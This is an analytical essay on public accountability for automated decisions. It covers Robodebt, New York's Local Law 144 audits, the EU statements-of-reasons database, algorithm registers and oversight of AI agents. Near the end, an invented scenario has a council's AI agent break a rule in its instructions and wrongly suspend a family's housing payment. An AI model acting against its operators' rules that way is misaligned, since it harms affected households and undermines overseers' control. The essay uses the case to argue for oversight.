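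The Department of Human Services compared what welfare recipients had declared each fortnight with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If a recipient did not explain a difference, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment, which was often a whole year. Someone might have earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits only in the second half, when she had no work. Averaged over the year, her income would be A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would record A$1,000 of undeclared income for each fortnight in which she had truthfully declared nothing.

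The department had previously investigated about 20,000 cases a year. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) reports that the department expected to handle about 783,000 in 2016–17. It managed this partly by no longer asking employers for the missing details. Recipients had to find payslips from up to five years earlier, though the department's website had advised keeping them for only six months.

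Together, the overview of the Royal Commission's findings, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) show fairly clearly who knew what.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law |
| 12 February 2015 | Human Services tells the ministers Marise Payne and Scott Morrison that the law would have to change |
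| 20 February 2015 | Morrison approves further work on the proposal, including on the necessary change to the law |
| March 2015 | The proposal for Cabinet omits averaging and states that no legislation is needed, and a Cabinet committee approves it |
| September 2016 | The automated system goes into full operation |
| January 2017 | Human Services pauses the system after public criticism, and the Ombudsman investigates |
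| April 2017 | The Ombudsman reports, and the scheme later resumes |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that aspects of averaging do not comply with the law |

The Ombudsman's investigation could have stopped the scheme in its second year. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, omitted the 2014 legal advice from the department's first reply. The Ombudsman's office later received the advice, along with a false explanation that it concerned a different proposal and that the department no longer thought legislation necessary.

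Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, criticised the scheme's unclear letters and poor service and made eight recommendations. But he also concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department at the time. This finding was very limited, because the system calculated debts in exactly those cases where information was missing. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, omitted that qualification when he tweeted that the report showed that the "system calculates debt accurately", as quoted in Junkee's *An Independent Report Has Slammed Centrelink's "Deficient" Robo-Debt System*.

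The government could therefore cite the investigation in the scheme's defence. Wilson bears much of the blame, but the Ombudsman had seen the 2014 advice before reporting and could have insisted on an independent legal opinion. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) was still praising "significant progress" on the eight recommendations, although clearer letters from the department would not make the debts lawful.

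A change of government led to the Royal Commission, which could compel people to testify. It obtained more than 958,000 documents, heard 115 witnesses, and reported in July 2023 that officials had acted dishonestly and colluded to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Its head, Catherine Holmes, also found that some of Morrison's evidence was untrue and that another former minister, Christian Porter, had misled the public, according to The New Daily (2023). Morrison rejected every finding against him.

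### What the victims received

The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. Not everyone paid, and Canberra Daily reports that the government collected more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people. The government later cancelled the debts and repaid the money.

The government first agreed to pay Robodebt victims A$112 million in compensation, in a settlement reached before the Royal Commission had uncovered what officials knew. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement, under which about 125,000 people will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). The second settlement was more than four times the size of the first, so the evidence of what officials had known greatly increased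 the victims' compensation.

The total cost to the government has passed A$2.4 billion, but Neos Kosmos puts A$1.76 billion of that down to forgiven debts. Nearly three-quarters of the total is therefore money the government had no right to claim, so the figure overstates how generous the redress was. In September 2026 parliament passed a law to stop taxes and income tests from reducing the compensation. According to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, the payments are due before the end of the year, about twelve years after the first legal advice.

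### What happened to the officials

The money came from public funds, and few officials lost any of their own. The table gives the findings against individuals and what followed.

| Who | Finding | Formal consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Kathryn Campbell, secretary of Human Services until 2017 | 12 breaches of the public service's code of conduct, but no corrupt conduct | Publicly named |
| Renée Leon, her successor | 13 breaches of the code | Publicly named |
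| Ten other current and former officials | 72 breaches of the code | Reprimands, fines and demotions recommended for the four still employed |
| Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services | Serious corrupt conduct for misleading Social Services officials in 2015 | No referral to prosecutors |
| Serena Wilson | Serious corrupt conduct for misleading the Ombudsman in 2017 | No referral to prosecutors |
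| Scott Morrison | No corrupt conduct | None |

The findings about the code come from a 2024 statement by Gordon de Brouwer, head of the Australian Public Service Commission. Campbell had caused averaging to resume in August 2017, when she knew or should have known that the debts might be wrong. Leon had told the Ombudsman in 2019 that the department's legal position was "not uncertain". Neither could be sanctioned because both had left the public service. Former officials found in breach only have to disclose the finding if asked when they seek public service work in the following five years. One of the four current officials also retired before the sanction took effect.

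The corruption findings took even longer. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first refused to investigate the six people the Royal Commission referred to it. Curtis, in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*, reported that one reason was that it could not impose sanctions. The Anti-Corruption Commission opened an investigation in April 2025 and published the result in March 2026, clearing four of the six. It found that Withnell had misled his colleagues about averaging, but it was not satisfied that he had meant to mislead the Cabinet committee.

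The scheme took A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning. In Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026), she called the lack of criminal charges "grossly disappointing". Her reaction makes sense even though many victims are receiving compensation, because compensation makes up for some of the harm but does not establish that an official who deceives an ombudsman will face consequences.

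There is a strong case for holding organisations liable, because an organisation can still pay after its staff have left. Staff at AI companies change jobs often, so liability for the company would probably be easier to enforce than sanctions on individual engineers. But liability may do little to deter a department that pays with public money, and an official who expects to retire before the inquiry starts has little to fear.

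### Whether punishment prevents learning

Many safety specialists would object to judging Robodebt by the number of people punished. If officials or engineers expect an investigator to use their records against them, they will write less down and admit less. The organisation then loses the information it needs to prevent the next failure, and blaming a few people may distract from the pressures that made their conduct likely.

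In *Does Public Accountability Work?*, Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart (2008) acknowledge this tension between deterrence and learning. If accountability is meant to prevent abuses of power, sanctions should be strong enough to deter wrongdoing. If it is meant to promote learning, officials must take the forum seriously but feel safe enough not to become defensive. A study of the oversight boards of eight Dutch public agencies illustrates the difficulty. Managers spoke openly with the boards and valued their advice, but when an agency was in conflict with its ministry, its board tended to side with management.

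Robodebt partly supports the objection. De Brouwer criticised officials who wrote messages such as "we need to discuss" so they could later deny knowing about a problem. He also chose not to name the ten less senior officials, partly because fear of publicity might make people less cooperative in future investigations.

The corruption inquiry offers more direct evidence. Its witnesses had to answer questions, but prosecutors could not use their answers against them in a criminal trial. Under this protection, Withnell said that he had always known the proposal involved averaging, and Wilson accepted that she had probably removed the 2014 advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission said that without these admissions, the evidence was not enough to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Australia learned more about what had happened but lost the chance to prosecute. The protection may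 not have been the only reason for the admissions, because the inquiry also had thousands of documents and the Royal Commission's hearings.

But removing the threat of punishment does not always make people honest. The Ombudsman could only investigate and make recommendations, yet Wilson still misled the office. An honest answer in 2017 would probably have ended a scheme that was supposed to save the government a great deal of money. Similarly, an AI company may hide an agent's failure because disclosure would delay a product, even if no regulator could fine the company.

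People who report problems also need protection from their own employers. In July 2026 an employee of Services Australia, which now runs the welfare system, alleged that she had been mistreated for taking part in the Royal Commission (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*). If she is right, immunity from prosecution would not have protected her from that mistreatment.

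### What aviation leaves to the courts

Aviation is the usual model for learning without blame. Under international rules, the only purpose of an official accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and investigators do not assign blame or liability. In the United States, courts cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in claims for damages.

Pilots can also report their own mistakes. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports about unsafe situations and removed the names before sharing them. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the American aviation regulator will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. European law has a similar principle, called just culture, that protects staff who make mistakes consistent with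 their training and experience, but not those who are grossly negligent or break rules on purpose.

Aviation therefore supports protecting honest mistakes but not abolishing consequences, which courts and regulators handle separately. Prosecutors can bring charges using their own evidence. Passengers and their families can sue, and on international flights an airline must pay compensation for death or injury of up to roughly US$200,000 per passenger, even if no one proves it was at fault. Aviation's protection for honest mistakes would not have covered Wilson's conduct, because the corruption inquiry found that she had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

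The same division could work for AI agents. The OpenAI employees who advised, before the attack on Hugging Face, that a test could continue might explain their reasoning more freely if they knew they would not lose their jobs over an honest misjudgement. OpenAI could still be required to compensate Hugging Face. Air accident investigators have a legal right to the wreckage and the flight recorders, so they do not depend entirely on what people choose to tell them. Investigators of AI agents often lack a similar right to the agents' logs, and a government that promised companies leniency before securing those logs would give up one of its few means of getting them.

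## What happened when the law required disclosure about algorithms

Air accident investigators can demand the evidence they need, whereas New York City's law on hiring software relies on disclosure. Local Law 144 requires employers to test certain tools for bias and publish the results, and leaves job applicants, researchers and a city agency to act on them. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, and three investigations have since examined how well it works.

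The law covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people for jobs and promotions. It might also cover an AI agent that ranked applicants, although the city did not write it with agents in mind. A law that made companies publish their agents' logs would face many of the same problems. It would work only if companies accepted that it applied to them, outsiders found and understood the logs, and an authority asked about what the logs contained.

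### The duties and the fines

Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer that uses an automated employment decision tool has three main duties:

1. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year.
2. The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website, with the date it started using the tool.
3. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell applicants who live in the city about it, including which qualifications and characteristics it assesses.

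The notice must also explain how to request a different selection process, but the city's rules do not oblige the employer to provide one.

The auditor compares the tool's results by sex, by race, and by each combination of the two. The main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

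American federal agencies have generally treated an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 does not adopt it or set any other minimum. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer that published this result and sent the required notices could keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. It might still be breaking other anti-discrimination laws, which other bodies enforce.

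The fines are up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so 30 days could cost as much as $44,000, and missing notices are fined separately. An employer can be fined for failing to audit, publish or notify, but this law has no fine for using a biased tool.

### Why a missing report proves nothing

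In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice.

The students found no report for about 95 per cent of these employers, but Wright and colleagues argue that nobody outside the companies can know how many were breaking the law. An employer without a visible report may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law does not apply. It may still be looking for an auditor, have an audit it has chosen not to publish, or have posted one where few people would look. Employers can also send notices by email or post, where the students could not see them. Wright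 and colleagues call this null compliance, meaning that a missing report cannot count as a violation because outsiders do not know whether the employer had to publish one.

The city's definition of a hiring tool makes the problem worse. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers who replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

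The study has some limits. The students spent at most 30 minutes on each employer and did not submit applications. Many employers were chosen because they had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for shops or warehouses. But few applicants would search harder than the students, who clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. Even the reports they found did not explain enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

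Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit might cost far more than the city's fines. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers are hiding bad results, but their figures are what one would expect if employers were doing so.

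The law changed some employers' behaviour. One told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also describes employers that avoided the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. It is unclear whether this reduced discrimination, because recruiters can be biased too, and the law does not require employers to publish impact ratios for human decisions.

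### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no central collection, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching websites. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering a particular tool and type of job. Only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published one. An industry report found that more than 98 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use software to manage job applications, although not all such software falls under the law.

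| What the researchers found | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| No date for when the employer started using the tool, which the law requires | 86% |
| No indication of which job the tool was for | 62% |
| Some applicants' race or sex missing | 83% |

The first figure seems to contradict Wright and colleagues, who found few low ratios, partly because it counts audits instead of ratios. Gerchick and colleagues also had a larger and later sample. One of the city's sample audits contains 23 ratios. If each ratio had an independent 2.3 per cent chance of being below 0.8, the rate in the earlier study, about 42 per cent of such audits would contain at least one low ratio. A single low ratio is therefore fairly weak evidence of bias, especially if it concerns a small group.

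High ratios can be misleading too. Some audits used invented applicants, which the rules allow when an employer has too little real data. In at least one case, the auditor scored these applicants with a random number generator. Random scores tend to favour no group, but they don't measure how the tool treats real people.

The rules also let employers share an audit based on several companies' data. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and others appeared to include results from the same analyses. Readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report, so an applicant to one company might be looking mostly at how the tool had treated applicants to another.

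Using the median can also hide bias. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and all ten are men, the published audit will not show this.

Despite these problems, some auditors and suppliers made confident claims. One supplier wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were not influenced by biases, but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

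Audits were harder to compare over time than they should have been because employers or auditors sometimes replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. The earlier results were then lost unless somebody had saved them. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

### How missing applicants change the result

Many applicants prefer not to state their race or sex. The auditor leaves them out of the calculation, which can change the result substantially. Suppose the tool that selected 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women also rejected 20 people whose sex the employer did not record.

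| Who the 20 people were | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 50 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.84 |
| All women | 50 of 100 | 42 of 120 | 0.70 |
| Ten men and ten women | 50 of 110 | 42 of 110 | 0.84 |
| All men | 50 of 120 | 42 of 100 | 0.99 |

A tool with a published ratio of 0.84 could actually be clearly above 0.8, well below it, or treating men and women almost equally. Six rejected women whose sex was not recorded would be enough to bring the actual ratio below 0.8 without changing the published figure.

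Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest possible impact ratios for the audits that reported how many people were missing. If everyone missing belonged to a single group, which they accept is unlikely, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the rest, the figure fell to 28 per cent. Many published audits therefore cannot rule out bias, though these calculations do not show that the tools were biased.

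Gaps in the data affect small groups most. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of applicants, and Wright and colleagues found that a fifth of all impact ratios were missing for this reason. Most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous people. The exclusion makes statistical sense, because a ratio based on a handful of applicants is unreliable, but it leaves these groups with no information about how the tools treat them.

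### The agency that had to enforce the law

The city assigned enforcement to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Vilda Vera Mayuga, then its commissioner, told the city council in June 2025 that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues". She said it had received few complaints and no new resources for the work, and she described its approach as "education-first" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

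Complaints may have been few because employers were obeying the law, or because complaints were not reaching the department that enforces it. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, tested the second explanation by having staff call the city's 311 helpline and pose as people with a complaint. The Comptroller published the results in December 2025. Three-quarters of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

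Even a perfect helpline would probably have received few complaints, because applicants cannot report a missing notice if they do not know that a tool assessed them. On its complaints page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invites people to report a missing audit, summary or notice, but does not invite complaints that a tool is biased.

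The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, including some concerning the auditors' independence, the data they had used and whether employers had posted the results properly. Nobody has confirmed these violations, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could ask the city's technology office for help, but it used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the rules.

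The names of the 32 companies came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group that employs some of Gerchick's team. This is a modest success for disclosure, because a public authority used scattered documents that researchers had collected. But the lists included only companies that had published something, so an employer that ignored the law completely would not have been on them.

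Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI Consulting conducts many of these audits, report that the department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and closer reviews. It declined to find out why so few people complained, to look systematically for unreported violations, or to investigate all 17 possible violations. It also said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is a weak defence because the department had barely looked and non-compliance with this law is so hard to detect.

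### Which parts of accountability failed

Local Law 144 created an actor, a forum and the possibility of fines, so as written it offered more than transparency. Bovens's seven elements help distinguish faults in the law from faults in its enforcement.

| Element | Under Local Law 144 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship between actor and forum | Employers answer to the city's department | Present, but only for employers that accept they are covered |
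| Obligation | They must audit, publish and notify | Easy to avoid |
| Explanation and justification | They publish ratios but need not defend a low one | Missing from the law |
| Account of the actor's own conduct | Audits may rest on other companies' data or invented applicants | Unreliable |
| Questions | The department could follow up on audits | Failed in practice |
| Judgement | The department found one problem where state auditors found at least 17 | Failed in practice, and the law sets no standard for bias |
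| Consequences | Fines for missing audits and notices | Possible, but rare at best |

The most serious fault in the design of Local Law 144 seems to be that employers don't have to justify their results. An employer whose tool selects far fewer women than men might have a good reason, such as a professional licence that the job requires and fewer women hold, or it might have no reason. The law treats both employers alike. Better enforcement would not change this, because the department could fine every employer that failed to publish without requiring any of them to justify a result.

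Some newer state laws do more than require disclosure. An Illinois law in effect since January 2026 makes it a civil rights violation to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in employment, and requires employers to give notice that they use AI. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that, as of June, the state had postponed its detailed rules on notices. The Illinois law gives courts and regulators a standard for judging employers, which a duty to publish ratios does not.

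From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to tell people which algorithmic tool they use, what it is for, and what personal data it analyses. Earlier versions of the bill would also have required employers to give the main reasons for a decision against someone, but lawmakers dropped that requirement. Rejected applicants will therefore learn about the software but may not learn why they were rejected. But under the law, using such a tool is no defence against a discrimination claim.

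### A tougher department in 2026

The department changed course after Zohran Mamdani became mayor. Its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. By April 2026, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) was advising companies to reassess how they complied with the city's rules. In the autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

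The department also has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Its commissioner can issue subpoenas, so it doesn't have to rely on what employers choose to post. In November, the law firm WilmerHale sent clients a warning, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), that lists automated hiring tools among the things companies should take stock of.

Probably none of this has yet led to a fine under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025. The Comptroller found that enforcement actions had been rare and that the department had not checked whether employers fixed the problems. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation still described enforcement as quiet but warned employers not to take comfort from this.

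The department has been far more effective at recovering wages. In September 2026, the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers* (2026) announced a settlement with DoorDash. The new data division helped recover the money, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. The agency can clearly analyse a company's records and obtain a large payment when it has the staff and the legal grounds. A wage case also has an obvious remedy, because investigators can work out what each worker should have received. Local Law 144 provides no way to measure what a rejected applicant has lost, and its fines would not go to the applicant.

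The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including those used in hiring, affect employees. The researchers may learn how many employers use such tools if they can question them directly, which would help resolve null compliance. But if they have to rely on public websites, they will run into the same problem as the Cornell students.

### The EU's database of moderation decisions

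The European Union solved one of New York's problems by collecting disclosures in one place. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post, limits its reach or suspends an account must usually send the user a statement of reasons. Since September 2023 the largest platforms have also had to submit each statement, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission runs. Most other platforms have had to do the same since February 2024, although the smallest companies are exempt.

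Researchers started using the database almost at once. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in its first 100 days and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and that X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies. This comparison would have taken longer if each platform had published its decisions on its own website instead.

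Companies can still choose what to reveal in a central database. Rishabh Kaushal and colleagues studied 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that the format left platforms a lot of discretion. A platform can satisfy the form's requirements by citing a broad rule in its terms of service, which tells a reader very little about why a particular post broke that rule. Facilities in the toxic-release inventory have a similar advantage because they also supply their own figures.

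The Commission has acted on some of these weaknesses. It introduced common templates for platforms' transparency reports and aligned the database with them in July 2025, which should make contradictions easier to spot. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking the Act through misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The fine is evidence that the Commission will punish a lack of transparency, but not that the database led to a penalty.

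The database is of little use to someone whose post has disappeared, because it contains a vast number of entries and no names. The statement the platform sends them is much more useful. The user can challenge the decision for free through the platform's complaints system and can then take it to a certified outside body, whose decision does not bind the platform. New York's applicants get no reason for their own rejection and no procedure for challenging it.

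### Registers of government algorithms

Some governments publish lists of the algorithms they use. These lists have had large gaps, even though compiling them should be easier than regulating private employers, because a government can order its own departments to report.

The United Kingdom made its register of algorithms compulsory for central government departments in February 2024. By January 2025 it held only 33 records, and in March parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the slow progress. Even a sparse register was useful to the committee, which could see how little departments had published and ask ministers why.

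Campaigners have found more in documents that the government did not intend to publish. In December 2024 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used a freedom of information request to obtain an internal assessment of software that helped the welfare department decide which benefit claims to investigate for fraud. The software had wrongly picked out people from some groups more than others, including by age, disability and nationality. The request worked because the department had a legal duty to respond to a specific question.

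The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022. Two years later its Court of Audit, which examines government spending, surveyed 70 central government organisations and counted 433 AI systems. Only 5 per cent were in the register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. The auditors could measure the gap because they asked the organisations directly what they used, which the Cornell students, working from public websites, could not do.

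One of the most substantial Dutch corrections began with journalists, who found in 2023 that students from migrant backgrounds were heavily overrepresented among those accused of fraud by the agency that pays student grants. An algorithm had helped the agency decide whose homes to check. The government commissioned research, apologised in 2024 and set aside €61 million to repay students. A good register might have revealed the algorithm earlier, but a description of its purpose would not have shown whom it singled out. To find that out, the reporters needed evidence about the people it affected.

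New York City also lists the algorithms its own agencies use. A city spokesperson said the annual report in March 2026 covered a record number of tools. But the State Comptroller, following up on a 2023 audit, found that the city still had no complete inventory, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). Agencies decide for themselves what to report, and some risk assessments are voluntary. The city had made progress by defining AI, issuing preliminary guidance on generative AI and setting up a steering committee.

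The Comptroller's follow-up was a slow form of accountability. In 2023 his office told the city what to fix, and three years later it checked and published what remained undone. It could not compel the city to make the remaining changes. The city also still lacked a formal way for the public to raise concerns about its AI systems, so a resident who found a worrying entry in the annual report had no obvious place to take it.

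The city council has passed laws to change this. The laws require a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to examine the tools that city agencies use, assess their risks and set up a process for complaints. The office was due by June 2026. By September the city had budgeted for six staff but had announced nothing further about the office's work.

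## What oversight of AI agents needs besides logs

Someone who finds a worrying entry in an AI agent's activity log may have nowhere to report it, as with New York's list of algorithms. The log provides evidence, but most of what accountability requires must come from outside it.

Suppose a local council lets an AI agent check housing payments and suspend them. The table lists what the council would need besides the agent's log.

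| Requirement | How it would work | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A named party who must answer | The head of housing payments answers for every suspension and can change the agent's permissions | The manager's time, and a contract that obliges the software supplier to help |
| A standard set in advance | A published rule forbids the agent to suspend a payment because of a data match alone | Slower action against people whom the council really is overpaying |
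| A forum with access and the power to question | An ombudsman can obtain the log, test the agent and interview staff | Specialist staff at public expense |
| A deadline for reasons | The council must explain a suspension within seven days of an objection | Enough staff to investigate even in busy weeks |
| Notice and a way to object | A letter tells the household that an agent acted, why, and whom to contact | Letters, phone staff and some objections without merit |
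| The power to stop or reverse | The officer who takes the call can restore the payment, and the manager can switch the agent off | Some payments to people who are not entitled to them |
| Consequences | The council makes good the losses and fixes the fault, and the ombudsman can publish its findings | Compensation and bad publicity |

A council could satisfy most of these requirements on paper without changing much. It might name a manager who has no power over the agent, or adopt a standard so vague that any suspension meets it. It could also write the standard after the agent has acted, and fit it to whatever the agent did.

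The power to stop an agent is a form of control, but a family about to lose its home needs the payment back before anyone finishes judging the council. How quickly an agent can be stopped depends on how it connects to other systems. In the Chinese identity scheme that He and colleagues describe, services that require accountability check an agent's credential on every call, so withdrawing the credential blocks its next call. If a service checked only at the start of a session, the agent might continue until the session ended.

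Cranefield and Oren borrow four kinds of consequences from research on public services: correcting the error, sanctioning those responsible, paying compensation, and guaranteeing that the failure will not happen again. The family needs its payment restored and any losses covered, while other families depend on the guarantee.

If the agent suspends 3,000 payments a year, a fifth of the households object, and each objection takes 90 minutes to handle, the council needs 900 hours of staff time, a little over half of one full-time job. Continuing to pay households during each investigation is more expensive. At £650 a month, two weeks of payments for each of the 600 investigations would come to about £180,000. The council would owe some of that anyway, and would have to try to recover the rest.

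### One wrong suspension, with logs only

In this invented case, a family pays £900 a month in rent, and the council sends £650 of it to the landlord on the 15th. The father's brother, who has the same surname and initial, once used the flat as his postal address. In February the brother starts a new job. On 1 March the council's agent begins checking payroll records. Two days later it mistakes the brother's record for the father's and suspends the payment because the household seems to earn too much. The log includes the payroll record, the comparison of names and addresses, and the command that suspended the payment.

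| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 March | The agent suspends the payment, and nobody tells the family |
| 15 March | The landlord receives nothing from the council |
| 2 April | The landlord asks the mother for the missing £650 |
| 6 April | She phones the council. The call handler sees only "change of income" and asks for payslips |
| 12 April | She sends the father's payslips. The agent files them, because nobody has set it up to reopen suspended cases |
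| 20 May | She asks the council for the family's data |
| 18 June | The council sends 46 pages of log, in which she recognises the brother's employer |
| 21 June | She asks why this happened. The council refers her to its software supplier, which replies that the council chose the matching settings |
| 8 July | A local councillor persuades the housing office to restore the payment and send the £2,600 it owes |

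The family has gone 127 days without help, and the landlord has started trying to evict them. The mother might never have found the mistake without the log, but she had to investigate it herself. Nobody has explained why the agent could act on a similar name, or checked whether other families have the same problem. Most real councils have a complaints or appeals procedure, so this example is harsher than many people would experience.

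### The same suspension with the full arrangement

This time the council has a rule against suspending payments based only on a data match. But it put the rule only in the agent's written instructions, and the agent does not follow it.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 March | The agent suspends the payment. A letter tells the family that the council believes the father has a new job, and explains how to object |
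| 5 March | The mother phones to say that he has not changed jobs. The officer restores the payment while the council investigates |
| 12 March | The head of housing payments writes that the agent confused the father with another man and broke the council's rule |
| 15 March | The landlord receives £650 as usual |
| 19 March | The council reports the breach to the ombudsman, who asks how many other suspensions broke the rule and why the software allowed them |
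| 9 April | After searching the logs, the council answers that there were 64, of which nine concerned the wrong person |
| 30 April | The ombudsman publishes its findings. The council compensates the households that lost money and changes the software to block such suspensions. Councillors question the head of housing payments about why nobody had tested the rule |

The family loses no money, and the log becomes more useful because the council uses it to find the other eight households. Suppose four of those had never objected, perhaps because they had moved, could not read the letter, or assumed the council must be right. The right to object would not have helped them, and they got their money back only because the ombudsman asked about cases beyond the one it was reviewing.

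### Records of the whole process

The councillors asked about testing, which would have taken place before the agent's first action, so the agent's own log cannot contain the answer. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) propose keeping records of the whole process around an automated decision so that an outsider can review it. They call this reviewability and divide the process into four stages.

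- **Commissioning** covers why an organisation wanted the system, what risks it considered and what it agreed with suppliers. The council would record why it wanted automatic suspensions.
- **Model building** covers the choice of data, training and testing. The supplier would record whether it had tested the matching on relatives with similar names.
- **Decision-making** covers how the organisation put the system into use, each decision, and what followed from it. This includes the agent's log, the letter and the missed rent.
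- **Investigation** covers audits and disclosures, such as what the council gave the ombudsman and when.

The idea comes from English administrative law, where judges mostly examine how a public body reached a decision rather than whether the decision was right. For example, officials must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and they cannot hand the decision over entirely to somebody else. A judge could apply these principles to the housing case without understanding how a language model works, by finding that the brother's wages were irrelevant to the father's claim.

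Cobbe and colleagues want organisations to keep records that are accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the people likely to ask for an account, rather than record everything. The 46-page log the mother received was relevant and accurate, but hardly comprehensible. Records should also cover what happens in practice, because staff and software often depart from the official procedure. A reviewer who read only the council's instructions to its agent would have concluded that the suspension was impossible.

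Oversight can also depend on the contract with a system's supplier. In an Australian case that Cobbe and colleagues cite, someone asked how an automated system had calculated rent subsidies and was refused the information because an outside company had supplied the system and its intellectual property was protected. A council that does not secure a right to its supplier's records before signing may have nothing to give an ombudsman.

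Reviewability seems well suited to agents, although its inventors had simpler systems in mind. An agent chooses many of its own steps, so more of the important evidence will come from the decision-making stage. But Cobbe and colleagues accept that even useful transparency has limited effect without accountability and control.

### What auditors need to see

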